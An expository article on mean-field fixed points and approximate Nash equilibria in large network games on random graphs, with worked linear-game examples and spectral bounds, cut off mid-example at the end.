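# Nash equilibrium in large games on random networks: the mean-field fixed point, its existence and uniqueness, and what it says about finite networks

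## Network games, best responses and random graphs

A network game is a model of people, firms or other decision-makers, each of whom cares directly only about the choices of those they are linked to. Economists use such games to study how hard students work, how new products spread and how much individuals contribute to a local public good. In a large population, usually nobody knows the exact network, so theorists treat it as random. A few averages can then often replace the thousands of separate conditions that define an equilibrium. The average used must be a mean-field fixed point, which means that if all players expect it and respond as well as they can, their responses produce the same average.

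A game has *players*, numbered 1 to n. Player i chooses an *action* x_i and receives a *payoff*, a number that depends on x_i and on the other players' actions. Player i's *best response* to the others' actions is the action that gives i the highest payoff, or the set of such actions if there are ties. A *profile* lists one action for every player. It is a *Nash equilibrium* if each action in it is a best response to the others, so that no player can gain by changing only their own action.

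A *fixed point* of a rule is an input that the rule returns unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 3" turns 10 into 8 but leaves 6 unchanged, so 6 is its fixed point. Carmona, in *Topics in Stochastic Games and Networks*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point of the rule that takes a profile and replaces every action in it with a best response to the others.

In a network game a graph records who affects whom. Players are the nodes, a link joins two players who affect each other, and the players at the other end of i's links are i's *neighbours*. Their number is i's *degree*, d_i. Player i's payoff depends on x_i and on the *neighbour average*

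z_i = (sum of the actions of i's neighbours) / d_i,

with z_i = 0 for a player who has no neighbours. The rest of the population still matters, but only through chains: my neighbour's neighbour influences my neighbour, who influences me.

*Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) has players respond to the sum of their neighbours' actions instead of the average, while *Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018) divides that sum by the size of the whole population. The choice changes the results, as the linear game below shows.

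### Complements and substitutes

Actions are *strategic complements* if a player's best response rises when the neighbours do more. For example, a student whose friends study for longer has more reason to do the same. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if the best response falls instead. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, give the example of a book that is easy to lend. Someone whose friend has bought it has little reason to buy another copy.

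Most of the theory can be seen at work in one simple game. Each player picks an action between 0 and 1 and receives

(a_i + βz_i)x_i − x_i²/2.

Here a_i is what player i would do with no influence from anybody, and β measures the strength of that influence. An extra unit of action is worth a_i + βz_i and costs x_i at the margin, so the payoff climbs until x_i reaches a_i + βz_i and falls after that. If this target lies between 0 and 1, it is the best response. If it is negative the best response is 0, and if it exceeds 1 the best response is 1, because the payoff is a parabola and the nearest permitted point is the highest one available. In short, the best response is a_i + βz_i cut off at 0 and 1. Positive β gives complements, negative β gives substitutes. (Bramoullé and Kranton write the same kind of rule with the opposite sign, so that their positive parameter means substitutes.)

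### Three players on a line

Put three players in a row, with links from the middle player to each end. Each end has one neighbour, the middle player, while the middle player averages over both ends. As long as no action hits a limit, equilibrium means

x_1 = a_1 + βx_2,
x_2 = a_2 + β(x_1 + x_3)/2,
x_3 = a_3 + βx_2.

Substituting the outer equations into the middle one leaves a single unknown:

x_2 = [a_2 + β(a_1 + a_3)/2] / (1 − β²).

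If all three players have the same a, and 0 < β < 1, everybody chooses a/(1 − β), or 1 if that exceeds 1. Ushchev and Zenou (2019), in *Social Norms in Networks*, show that in a linear game with neighbour averages and complements, identical players choose identical actions on every network. Position therefore matters only if the players differ. Suppose one player is keen, with a = 0.4, and the other two have a = 0.1.

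| Influence | Keen player's place | Left | Middle | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | middle | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | left | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| β = −0.5 | middle | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.13 |
| β = −0.5 | left | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

With complements, the keen player raises the total more from the middle, because both other players respond to that player's action. With substitutes, the keen player raises the total less from the middle, because the action discourages two people instead of one. The zeros come from the cut-off. In the third row, the formula would give the end players a negative action, about −0.13. If they both choose 0 instead, the middle player chooses 0.4, and each end player's target is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. The best available choice for each end player is therefore 0, so the profile is an equilibrium.

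Equilibrium actions depend on whether players respond to the sum or the average of their neighbours' actions. Bramoullé and Kranton solve a line of five identical players, each of whom would choose 1 alone and adds 0.3 times the sum of the neighbours' actions. The middle player does most (about 2.32), the players next to the middle do less (2.19) and the ends do least (1.66). If the 0.3 term is subtracted instead, the ends do most, the players next to them do least, and the middle player is in between. With complements and neighbour averages, all five would choose the same action. Comparing results across this literature therefore requires first checking which normalisation each paper uses.

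### Random graphs

A random graph is a network whose links are drawn by chance. The simplest is the *Erdős–Rényi* graph, in which each pair of players is linked with the same probability p, independently of all other pairs. With n players, each has p(n − 1) neighbours on average. In *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games*, Parise and Ozdaglar (2021) recall the classical threshold for connectivity, log(n)/n. If p shrinks more slowly than this as n grows, the probability that the network is connected approaches 1. A network is connected if a path of links joins any two players.

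The *stochastic block model* divides players into communities, and the probability of a link between two players depends on their communities. It is the standard way to model homophily, the tendency of people to link with others like themselves. In a school with two groups, for example, two students might be linked with probability 0.8 if they are in the same group and 0.1 if they are not.

Members of the same community in a block model all have the same expected number of neighbours. Degrees in real networks vary far more, and the *configuration model* fixes them in advance. Each player i has a degree d_i and that many half-links, with the degrees adding up to an even number. Two half-links are picked at random and joined, and this repeats until none remain. The procedure can join a player to themselves or link the same pair twice. If it does neither, the result is equally likely to be any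 of the simple networks with those degrees. Under suitable assumptions on the degrees, the network around a typical player looks like a tree, with almost no short loops. This makes the mathematics much easier but is unrealistic for friendship networks, where two friends of the same person are often friends with each other.

*Graphons* cover the Erdős–Rényi and block models and much else. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1, with W(x, y) = W(y, x) when links run both ways. The inputs are player types: a location, say, or membership of a community. Sampling a network with n players takes two steps:

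1. Draw a type t_i for each player, uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and independently of the others.
2. Link each pair i and j with probability W(t_i, t_j), again independently.

If W equals p everywhere, this is the Erdős–Rényi graph. If W is constant on rectangles, it is a block model whose communities are intervals of types. *Graphon games* gives a smoother example, with players located along a street and W(x, y) = min(x, y) × (1 − max(x, y)). Two players at the midpoint link with probability 0.25, and a player at the midpoint links with one at 0.1 with probability 0.05. Averaging W(x, y) over all y gives the expected share of the population that neighbours a player of type x, which here is x(1 − x)/2. This share is 12.5% at the midpoint and 4.5% at 0.1, so a player at the midpoint can expect nearly three times as many neighbours as one at 0.1.

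Graphons were first used as limits of growing networks, and only later to generate random networks. According to *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (Otsuka, 2025), a sequence of networks converges if, for any fixed small network, such as a triangle, the proportion of copies of it in the large networks converges. A finite network can also be written as a graphon W. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into n equal pieces, one per player, then W(x, y) is 1 when the players whose pieces contain x and y are linked, and 0 otherwise. Networks of 50 and 5,000 players then become functions on the same square, so the distance between them can be measured.

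### Dense and sparse networks

Whether a population average can replace neighbour averages depends mostly on how many neighbours people have. Here, a network sequence is *dense* if the typical number of neighbours grows without bound, however slowly, as the population grows, and *sparse* if that number stays bounded.

Suppose each neighbour plays 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. For a player with d neighbours, the neighbour average has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5/√d. The standard deviation is 0.25 with 4 neighbours, so the average is often 0.25 or 0.75. It falls to 0.05 with 100 neighbours and 0.005 with 10,000. In a dense network, chance differences between neighbourhoods are therefore small, and players of the same type face nearly the same z_i. In a sparse network, these differences persist as the network grows, because a player with three neighbours still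 has three, and the average over them is as noisy as before.

The calculation behind the square-root rule assumes that neighbours are independent, but players in a game respond to one another, possibly in circles. A separate argument is needed to determine whether averaging still works with this feedback.

Authors define "sparse" differently. Parise and Ozdaglar's 2021 survey calls a network of n players sparse if the number of links grows more slowly than n². By this definition, an Erdős–Rényi graph with p = (log n)²/n is sparse. But with a million players, each has about 190 neighbours on average, and this number keeps growing with n, so for averaging over neighbours the graph behaves like a dense one. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, also class networks with slowly growing degrees as sparse. They argue that most large real networks are sparse because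 people and firms can maintain only a limited number of connections. If they are right, the theory for dense networks, which is better developed, covers the less common case.

### Why look for a limit

Three equations were easy to solve, but a game with n players has n coupled equations. The cut-offs add to the difficulty because each player's action may be 0, 1 or in between, which gives 27 possible patterns for three players and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Carmona, Cooney and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Graphon Games*, cite this kind of rapid growth in complexity as their reason for studying infinitely many players.

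There may also be more than one equilibrium. The three-player line has three when every a is 1 and β is −2: the ends play 1 and the middle 0, the middle plays 1 and the ends 0, or everybody plays 1/3. Bramoullé and Kranton note that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players in public-goods games where a neighbour's contribution is a perfect substitute for one's own.

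Still, when β lies strictly between −1 and 1, a computer can quickly approximate the equilibrium of even a very large network by starting from any profile and applying the best responses repeatedly. The main obstacle is then getting the network data. A population of 10,000 contains almost 50 million pairs, and somebody has to find out whether each pair is linked. Otsuka points to the cost of collecting such data and to privacy, which can rule it out altogether. Even with the data, the solution would hold only for that network and might tell us little about the school next door.

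A statistical description is much easier to obtain. Researchers can ask people how many friends they have in each group without asking who those friends are, and the answers can be enough to estimate a block model. The hope is that large networks drawn from the same model have nearly the same equilibrium, so that knowing the model is enough. Parise and Ozdaglar illustrate this with networks of 20, 60 and 300 players drawn from a block model in which 20% of players are red and 80% blue. As the population grows, the equilibrium actions approach 1.3 for every red player and 2.1 for every blue one. The colours differ because the sum of neighbours' actions is divided by n, so neighbours have more total weight for players who have more of them. With neighbour averages, all the players would act alike because they share the same payoff function. Either way, the equilibrium in a large network hardly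 depends on which particular links were drawn.

A limit of this kind replaces n unknown actions with one unknown average, or one for each group, and the equilibrium condition becomes a fixed-point equation for these averages. A player in a finite network who responds to the limiting average will usually choose a slightly suboptimal action, because the average among their own neighbours differs from it. One can therefore generally expect at most an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player, or only a small share of players, could gain more than a small amount ε by changing their action.

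## What counts as an asymptotic Nash equilibrium

The ε in an ε-Nash equilibrium limits a player's *regret*, the most they could gain by changing only their own action:

r_i = (highest payoff available to i, given z_i) − (payoff i actually gets).

No player is their own neighbour, so z_i does not change when player i switches actions. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero.

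In the linear game, if the target a_i + βz_i lies between 0 and 1, regret is half the squared distance from x_i to the target. A distance of 0.1 gives a regret of 0.005, and a distance of 0.01 gives a regret of 0.00005.

An *asymptotic Nash equilibrium* is a sequence of profiles, one for each network size n, such that the profile for size n is an ε_n-Nash equilibrium and ε_n tends to zero. A single value of ε means little unless one knows how much payoffs vary, because regret is measured in the same units as payoff. Switching from euros to cents multiplies regret by 100 without changing anyone's behaviour. But the choice of units doesn't affect whether ε_n tends to zero, as long as payoffs keep the same scale as n grows.

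That still leaves open what an ε-Nash equilibrium is, and authors mean different things by it.

### Every player, most players or the average player

Three versions are in use:

- **Every-player version:** no player's regret exceeds ε.
- **Share version:** at most a share ε of the players have regret above ε.
- **Average version:** the average of all n regrets is at most ε.

Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, start from the every-player version. Otsuka uses the share version, and so does *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024). Other papers use two numbers, one for the limit on regret and one for the share of players exempt from it. Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, call this an (ε, p)-Nash equilibrium on a large subset, while Guilherme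 Carmona (2004), in *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, calls it an (ε, δ)-equilibrium. Djete and Touzi also define an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium, but their δ sets how extreme a player's starting position can be before the limit on regret stops applying.

The every-player version implies the other two with the same ε. The average version also limits how many players can have high regret. If average regret is 0.01, at most 10% of players can have regret above 0.1, because a larger group would alone push the average above 0.01. In general, if average regret is at most ε, at most a share √ε of players have regret above √ε. A sequence of profiles that satisfies the average version therefore also satisfies the share version, with √ε in place of ε at each size.

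Conversely, the share version implies the average version when regret is bounded. If nobody's regret can exceed M, the exempt players add at most εM to the average, which is then at most ε + εM. Without a bound, the implication can fail. If one player out of n has a regret of n and everybody else has none, the exempt share is 1/n, which vanishes as n grows, but the average regret is 1 at every n. *A label-state formulation of stochastic graphon games and approximate equilibria* (Lacker and Soret, 2022) assumes bounded payoffs, so the two versions are equivalent in the limit in its setting.

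Neither version implies the every-player version, even with bounded payoffs, as a star network shows. One player, the hub, is linked to all the others, who are linked only to the hub. Everyone plays the linear game with a = 0.25 and β = 0.5, so in the only equilibrium everyone chooses 0.5. If the hub chooses 1 instead, each outer player faces a neighbour average of 1 and best-responds with 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The hub's target is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, so the hub misses it by 0.375 and has a regret of 0.07.

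| Players | Largest regret | Share with any regret | Average regret | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 10% | 0.007 | 0.775 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1% | 0.0007 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 0.00007 | 0.750 |

As the star grows, these profiles form an asymptotic Nash equilibrium in the share and average versions but not in the every-player version. Every player except the hub plays an exact best response, yet the average action approaches 0.75, which is 1.5 times its equilibrium value.

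Both weaker versions count all players equally, however much influence they have. A player's total weight in other people's neighbour averages is the sum of 1/d_i over that player's neighbours i. This is n − 1 for the hub, 1/(n − 1) for an outer player, and 1 for everyone if all players have the same degree. If the same stubborn player is in a network of 1,000 where every pair is linked, the others move by only about 0.0005. Exempting a few players can therefore do much more harm in a network with hubs.

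The choice of version also affects how dense a network has to be. In *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, Lacker and Soret (2020) study players who drift at random and are penalized both for steering and for ending up far from their neighbours' average. Everyone follows the strategy that would be optimal in an infinite population. Regret may differ between players, and for a player with d neighbours it is at most a constant divided by √d. With all the model's parameters set to 1, this bound is about 0.87/√d, or 0.43 with four neighbours and 0.087 with 100.

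The every-player version requires even the least connected player to have many neighbours. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, this happens if the expected degree is at least c log n for some fixed c > 1. The average version only requires the expected degree to grow without bound. The difference comes from a few poorly connected players. In a graph with a million players and an average of ten neighbours each, about 450 players have exactly one neighbour. The bound for each of them is 0.87, but together they add only 0.0004 to the average.

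### One network or an average over networks

On a random network, a player's regret depends on which network forms, so it matters whether payoffs are averaged over networks before regret is computed. Lacker and Soret (2020) fix the realised network before computing costs, and call this the *quenched* regime, a term from statistical physics. Regret is then what a player could gain by changing strategy on the network that actually formed. The alternative is to average payoffs over all the networks that might have formed, so that regret is what a player could gain without knowing which one did.

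Regret measured on averaged payoffs can differ greatly from regret on the realised network. Suppose a player's payoff is −(x − z)², and the neighbour average z is 0.2 on half of the possible networks and 0.8 on the other half. If the player doesn't know the network, the best choice is 0.5, so regret on averaged payoffs is zero. On either actual network, however, 0.5 misses the best response by 0.3, which gives a regret of 0.09. Small regret on every realised network guarantees small regret on averaged payoffs, but the reverse is false. Choosing 0.5 is correct for players who don't know the network, but their game differs from the one in which players know it. A researcher who studies one school needs the quenched statement, which concerns regret on the realised network, because the school has only one network.

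Quenched statements vary in strength. An expected regret of 0.001 could mean a regret of 0.001 on every network, or a regret of 1 on one network in a thousand and none on the rest. If expected regret tends to zero, large regrets become rare but may still occur infinitely often along a sequence of networks. The stronger claim is that regret tends to zero with probability 1 along the sequence drawn.

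Whether the stronger claim holds depends on how fast bad networks become rare. Suppose we draw one network of each size independently, and the network with n players is bad with probability 1/n. The expected number of bad networks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, and with probability 1 infinitely many networks are bad. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number is about 1.6, and with probability 1 there are no bad networks beyond some size.

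Lacker and Soret's 2022 paper contains results of both strengths. Its most general theorem covers networks that converge to a graphon. Each player receives a random type from a narrow range and follows the strategy that is optimal for that type in the limit game. The expected regret, averaged over players and types, tends to zero, but some players may still have large regrets under some assignments of types. Another theorem shows that the largest regret in the population tends to zero for almost every draw of types. In that theorem, however, every pair of players interacts with strength W(t_i, t_j), instead of being linked with that probability as in a random graph. Only the types are random, which removes much of the noise that a player in a random graph faces. Otsuka's limit theorems involve no probability, because they cover every sequence of networks that converges in a suitable sense.

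### Games with a continuum of players

The share version comes from games with infinitely many players. As *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) recounts, Robert Aumann proposed in 1964 that a market of many insignificant traders should be modeled with as many traders as a line has points. David Schmeidler extended Nash's existence theorem to games of this kind in 1973. A single player in such a game has no weight, so equilibrium only requires *almost every* player to respond optimally, meaning that the exceptions have a total weight of zero. In a finite population, the nearest equivalent is to allow a small share of exceptions.

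In 1984, Andreu Mas-Colell formulated games without named players. In his formulation, a game is a distribution of payoff functions across the population. An equilibrium is a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions such that, with probability 1, a randomly drawn pair has an action that is optimal for its payoff function, given how the population behaves.

Guilherme Carmona connects these games to finite ones in a setting with no network, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the distribution of everyone's actions. He shows that a strategy is an equilibrium of the continuum game exactly when it is an asymptotic Nash equilibrium, in the share version, of some sequence of ever larger finite games that approximate the continuum game. The same holds for the every-player version if there are finitely many actions, or if a single limit on how sharply payoffs can change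 applies to all players.

His example also shows why exact equilibria of finite games would not be enough. There are two actions, and a player's payoff is the share of the population that chooses the same action. In the continuum, an even split is an equilibrium. With 100 players split 50–50, anyone who switches joins a group of 51 and gains 0.01. With n players the gain is 1/n, so the even split is an asymptotic Nash equilibrium, even in the every-player version, but it is never an exact equilibrium of the finite game. Unless players can randomise, the only exact equilibria, however large n is, are the two in which everyone chooses the same action, and half the population would have to switch to reach either of them from an even split.

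### Small regret far from equilibrium

An ε-Nash equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020) even gives a game with infinitely many players that has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every positive ε but no exact Nash equilibrium.

The same gap appears in finite games when players cannot randomize between actions. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) considers games whose payoffs are independent random draws from a continuous distribution. As the number of players grows, the probability that an exact equilibrium exists tends to about 0.63, but for any fixed ε > 0 the probability that an ε-Nash equilibrium exists tends to 1. On networks, an exact equilibrium can be much less likely to exist. In the games that *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy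 network games* (2026) analyses, certain small patterns of players rule out an exact equilibrium. The expected number of these patterns grows in proportion to n, and the probability that a large random network contains none of them is at most a constant divided by n.

Having exactly one equilibrium does not close the gap either. Take any network in which everybody has at least one neighbour, and let each player's payoff be

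−(x − g(z))², with g(z) = 0.5 + 0.99(z − 0.5).

The best response is g(z), so players want to match their neighbours' average, but 1% closer to 0.5. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.5. If the player farthest from 0.5 in an equilibrium is at distance D, that player's neighbours average at most D away from 0.5, so the player's best response is at most 0.99D away. The player chooses that best response in equilibrium, so D ≤ 0.99D, which means D is zero.

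If everyone chooses 0.9, each player's neighbour average is 0.9 and the best response is 0.896. Each player misses it by 0.004 and so has a regret of 0.004² = 0.000016. This profile satisfies all three versions of ε-Nash with ε = 0.000016 on every such network, although it is 0.4 away from the only equilibrium. Regret is also at most 0.000016 if everyone chooses the same action anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

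Two effects combine here. Squaring turns a small miss into a tiny regret, and feedback turns a small miss by everyone into a large distance from equilibrium. Suppose that a player's best response changes by at most k times the change in the neighbour average, with k below 1, and that every player is within δ of their best response. The argument about the farthest player now gives D ≤ kD + δ, where D is the largest distance from equilibrium. So

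D ≤ δ/(1 − k).

With k = 0.99 and δ = 0.004, the bound is 0.4, which equals the gap in the example. With k = 0.5 and the same δ, it would be 0.008. To guarantee that everyone is within 0.01 of equilibrium when k = 0.99, regret has to be below 10⁻⁸.

If k stays fixed below 1 and payoffs keep this shape, the bound shrinks to zero as regret does, so asymptotic Nash equilibria in the every-player version approach the exact equilibrium. The share and average versions don't guarantee this. In the star, k is only 0.5, yet the outer players stay 0.25 away from equilibrium at every network size. On networks where everyone has the same degree, the average version is enough, because the same bound holds when δ is the average miss and D is the average distance.

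According to Djete and Touzi, Roy Radner introduced ε-equilibria to model approximate rationality, particularly in markets with a few large firms, where expecting exact best responses may be unrealistic. On this view, the profile at 0.9 is reasonable even though players ignore a gain of 0.000016. Payoffs in the game vary by almost 1, and if attention takes any real effort, that effort would outweigh the gain from moving. Players who kept best-responding would need about 370 rounds to get within 0.01 of equilibrium, and none of them would gain more than 0.000016 in any round.

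But this defence also undermines the equilibrium as a prediction. If players ignore gains of that size, they might all stay at 0.9, or at 0.1, and the theory gives no reason to expect 0.5. The same problem arises outside network games. In a model of the business cycle published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Akerlof and Yellen show that when firms are slow to adjust wages and prices, each firm's loss is second-order in the size of the shock, but the effect on the economy is first-order.

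The linear game behaves the same way. Let β = 0.5 and let everyone's a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, so that the equilibrium moves from 0.4 to 0.6. If everyone keeps playing 0.4, each player's target is 0.5 and each has a regret of 0.005, while the average action is 0.2 too low. Halving the shock divides the regret by four but only halves the gap in the average action. Payoffs can also be far from their equilibrium values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-player game in which one of the ε-Nash equilibria has very different payoffs from the only exact equilibrium, although ε there is 1, which is not small.

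The objection is therefore correct that small regret alone does not predict what people will do. It does not affect the weaker claim that nobody has much to gain by deviating, which is all the definition requires. To predict actions from that claim, we also need payoffs that fall clearly on either side of the best response, feedback that stays well below one-for-one, and some assurance that the exempt players are not hubs.

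## How many equilibrium conditions become one equation

Take the linear game on a dense Erdős–Rényi graph with n players, where each pair is linked with probability p. Let each player's a_i be an independent draw from one distribution, and write b(a, z) for the best response, which is a + βz cut off at 0 and 1. A Nash equilibrium solves n equations,

x_i = b(a_i, z_i) for i = 1, …, n,

and these are coupled because each z_i contains other players' actions. Four steps turn them into one equation for m, the average action in the population.

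1. **One player barely moves the average.** If a player switches from 0 to 1, m rises by 1/n. The neighbour average of each neighbour rises by about 1/(np), because everyone has roughly np neighbours. With 1,000 players and p = 0.1, these changes are 0.001 and 0.01. Nobody has the influence of the hub in a star.
2. **Neighbour averages are close to m.** A player's neighbours are a random sample of the population, so z_i differs from m only by sampling error.
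3. **Each player responds to m.** The best response moves by at most |β| times the change in z, so b(a_i, z_i) is close to b(a_i, m).
4. **The responses have to average to m.** The left-hand sides of the n equations average to m. The right-hand sides average to roughly the mean of b(a_i, m) over all players, and in a large population this is close to the expected value of b(a, m) when a is drawn at random.

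If Φ(m) stands for that expected value, the limit equation is

m = Φ(m), where Φ(m) = E[b(a, m)].

The link probability p drops out of the equation because players respond to their neighbours' average action, which has the same expected value over 100 random neighbours as over 500. If players responded to the sum of their neighbours' actions divided by n, each would face about pm instead of m, and p would stay in the equation.

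### Solving the linear game

Suppose everyone has a = 0.3 and so would choose 0.3 without any influence. With complements and β = 0.4, the equation is m = 0.3 + 0.4m, so m = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is two thirds higher. With substitutes and β = −0.4, it is m = 0.3 − 0.4m, so m = 0.3/1.4, or about 0.214, which is a little under a third lower than 0.3.

Identical players are a poor test of the reduction, because they can all choose the same action on any network in which everyone has a neighbour. So we give half the players a = 0.2 and the other half a = 0.4. The mean is still 0.3 and no action hits a limit, so m is the same as before. In the limit, the two types choose 0.4 and 0.6 when β = 0.4, and about 0.11 and 0.31 when β = −0.4. In a finite network, a player with more a = 0.4 neighbours than usual faces a slightly higher z_i, and so chooses a slightly higher action if β is positive and a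 slightly lower one if β is negative.

Φ averages the players' best responses, which can differ from the best response of an average player. Suppose half the players have a = 0, half have a = 0.6, and β = −0.4. The first half would choose a negative action if they could, so they choose 0. The equation becomes m = (0.6 − 0.4m)/2, which gives m = 0.25. If every player had the mean value a = 0.3, m would be 0.214.

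### The gap in the argument

The second step treats the neighbours' actions as a random sample. That is correct if all actions are fixed first and chance draws the links afterwards. The neighbour averages then have a standard deviation around m of about

s√((1 − p)/(np)),

where s is the standard deviation of actions across the population. (The factor 1 − p appears because a sample that covers a large share of the population leaves less to chance.) With 1,000 players, p = 0.1 and actions of 0.4 and 0.6, s is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.0095.

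In equilibrium, the links come first and players adapt to them. The terms in z_i therefore depend on who is linked to whom, so the law of large numbers for independent terms does not apply.

In a network of 1,000 players with p = 0.1, if all of one player's neighbours choose 1 and everybody else chooses 0, the population average is about 0.1 but that player's neighbour average is 1. Someone who sees the network before choosing the actions can therefore make one player's neighbour average very different from the population average. The reduction works only if no choice of actions can do this to many players at once.

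The gap affects only one direction of the argument. If m solves m = Φ(m) and each player i chooses b(a_i, m), the actions depend on the a_i but not on the links, so ordinary sampling theory applies. In the example with β = 0.4 and 1,000 players, a typical player's action differs from the best response by about 0.4 × 0.0095 = 0.0038, and the average regret is about 0.000007. As n grows, such profiles form an asymptotic Nash equilibrium in the average version. The converse, that *every* equilibrium of a large network has an average that nearly solves the equation, is harder to prove.

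### A bound for all profiles at once

The converse follows from a bound that holds for every action profile x, even one chosen with full knowledge of the network. Let A be the matrix with A_ij = 1 if players i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The actions of i's neighbours then sum to the i-th entry of Ax. Replacing each link with its probability would make this sum p times the total of everyone else's actions, or about npm. The error from this replacement is therefore (A − EA)x, where EA is the matrix of link probabilities.

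The *norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. When actions lie between 0 and 1, the length of a profile x (the square root of the sum of the squared actions) is at most √n. The length of the error vector is therefore at most √n times the norm of A − EA, for every x. The root-mean-square error in the neighbour sums is this length divided by √n, so it is at most the norm.

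Random matrix theory supplies the size of this norm. Benaych-Georges, Bordenave and Knowles (2017), in *Spectral radii of sparse random matrices*, prove a bound which implies that, once np grows faster than log n, the norm is about 2√(np(1 − p)) with high probability. Neighbour sums have about np terms, so dividing by np gives

root-mean-square of (z_i − m) ≤ about 2√((1 − p)/(np)).

With p = 0.1 this is 0.19 for 1,000 players and 0.006 for a million.

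Dividing by np is an approximation, because z_i is defined using the player's actual degree. With p = 0.1, the least connected of 1,000 players has about 70 neighbours instead of 100, and the least connected of a million has about 98,500 instead of 100,000. *On hitting times for simple random walk on dense Erdös-Rényi random graphs* (2013) shows that the resulting correction tends to zero in dense graphs. *Spectral gaps of random graphs and applications* (2012) works with the actual degrees directly. It bounds every eigenvalue except the one for constant profiles by a constant divided by the square root of the average degree. It also shows that if links are added one at a time, these eigenvalues are already close to zero when the network becomes connected, at which point players have only about log n neighbours on average.

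The bound can be halved. If everyone plays the same action, every neighbour average equals that action exactly, so only differences between players can cause an error. Subtracting m from every action before applying the matrix replaces the length √n by s√n, and the bound becomes

2s√((1 − p)/(np)).

The standard deviation s of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the error is at most 0.095 for 1,000 players and 0.003 for a million. This bound is exactly twice the sampling error for actions fixed in advance, so letting the actions depend on the network in any way at most doubles the error.

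The factor comes from the distribution of eigenvalues. *A semicircle law for the normalized Laplacian of sparse random graphs* (2025) studies a symmetric version of the neighbour-averaging matrix, multiplied by √(np). In large graphs, the eigenvalues of this scaled matrix follow a semicircle distribution between −2 and 2. Their root-mean-square size, 1, corresponds to a profile chosen without looking at the network, and the edge of the semicircle, 2, corresponds to the worst possible profile.

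The bound also limits how many players can have neighbour averages far from m. If k players have averages at least 0.5 away from m, the mean squared error is at least 0.25k/n. By the halved bound, this error is at most (1 − p)/(np), so k is at most about 4(1 − p)/p. For p = 0.1, the limit is about 36 players, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

The theorem by Benaych-Georges and colleagues does not guarantee the figure of 0.19 for 1,000 players, because its correction term, which can matter in small networks, has an unspecified constant. *Concentration of the spectral norm of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) gives a bound with explicit constants, showing that the norm exceeds 172√(np) with probability at most e^(−np/8). For a million players with p = 0.1, this guarantees a root-mean-square error below 0.54, about 90 times the asymptotic figure. For 1,000 players the guarantee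 is 17, which is useless when actions lie between 0 and 1. The asymptotic formula is the better guide to the size of the error, and the explicit bound is useful mainly in proofs.

### From the bound to the equation

Given the bound, the third and fourth steps hold for any equilibrium. Let x be a Nash equilibrium with average m, and let δ be the root-mean-square distance between the neighbour averages z_i and m. Each x_i is within |β| × |z_i − m| of b(a_i, m), so m is within |β|δ of the average of b(a_i, m) over the players. With β = 0.4 and the halved bound, |β|δ is at most about 0.038 for 1,000 players and 0.0012 for a million.

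The last step is to replace the average over the actual players with the expected value Φ(m). The dependence problem recurs here on a smaller scale. Because m depends on which a_i were drawn, the law of large numbers has to hold for all values of m at once. It does, because b(a, m) changes by at most |β| times the change in m. If the player average and Φ(m) agree at 100 evenly spaced values of m, they cannot be far apart in between.

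Every equilibrium average therefore solves m = Φ(m) up to an error that vanishes as n grows. This holds even if there are several equilibria or |β| is 1 or more. For example, with a = 1 for everyone and β = −2, the line of three players has equilibria in which some play 1 and others play 0. On a large dense Erdős–Rényi graph with the same a and β, nearly all players face almost the same z, so they choose almost the same action, which must be close to 1/3.

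How close an approximate solution is to an exact one is a separate matter, which depends on the shape of Φ.

### Several groups, several equations

A single average is not enough if players in different communities meet different people. In a stochastic block model with K groups, let w_l be group l's share of the population and q_kl the probability of a link between a member of group k and a member of group l. A member of group k has about n × q_kl × w_l neighbours in group l, so the share of that player's neighbours who belong to group l is

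π_kl = q_kl w_l / (q_k1 w_1 + … + q_kK w_K).

The neighbour average in group k is then close to π_k1 m_1 + … + π_kK m_K, where m_l is the average action in group l. Averaging the best responses within each group gives K equations in K unknowns:

m_k = Φ_k(π_k1 m_1 + … + π_kK m_K), for k = 1, …, K.

The uniform bound still holds because the results of Benaych-Georges and colleagues allow link probabilities to differ between pairs, as long as all expected degrees grow at comparable rates.

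Take the school with link probabilities of 0.8 within a group and 0.1 between groups, and let a quarter of the students belong to a minority. About 73% of a minority student's friends are then from the minority, and 96% of a majority student's friends are from the majority. Let β = 0.4, with a = 0.4 in the minority and a = 0.2 in the majority. The two equations are

m_1 = 0.4 + 0.4(0.73m_1 + 0.27m_2),
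m_2 = 0.2 + 0.4(0.04m_1 + 0.96m_2),

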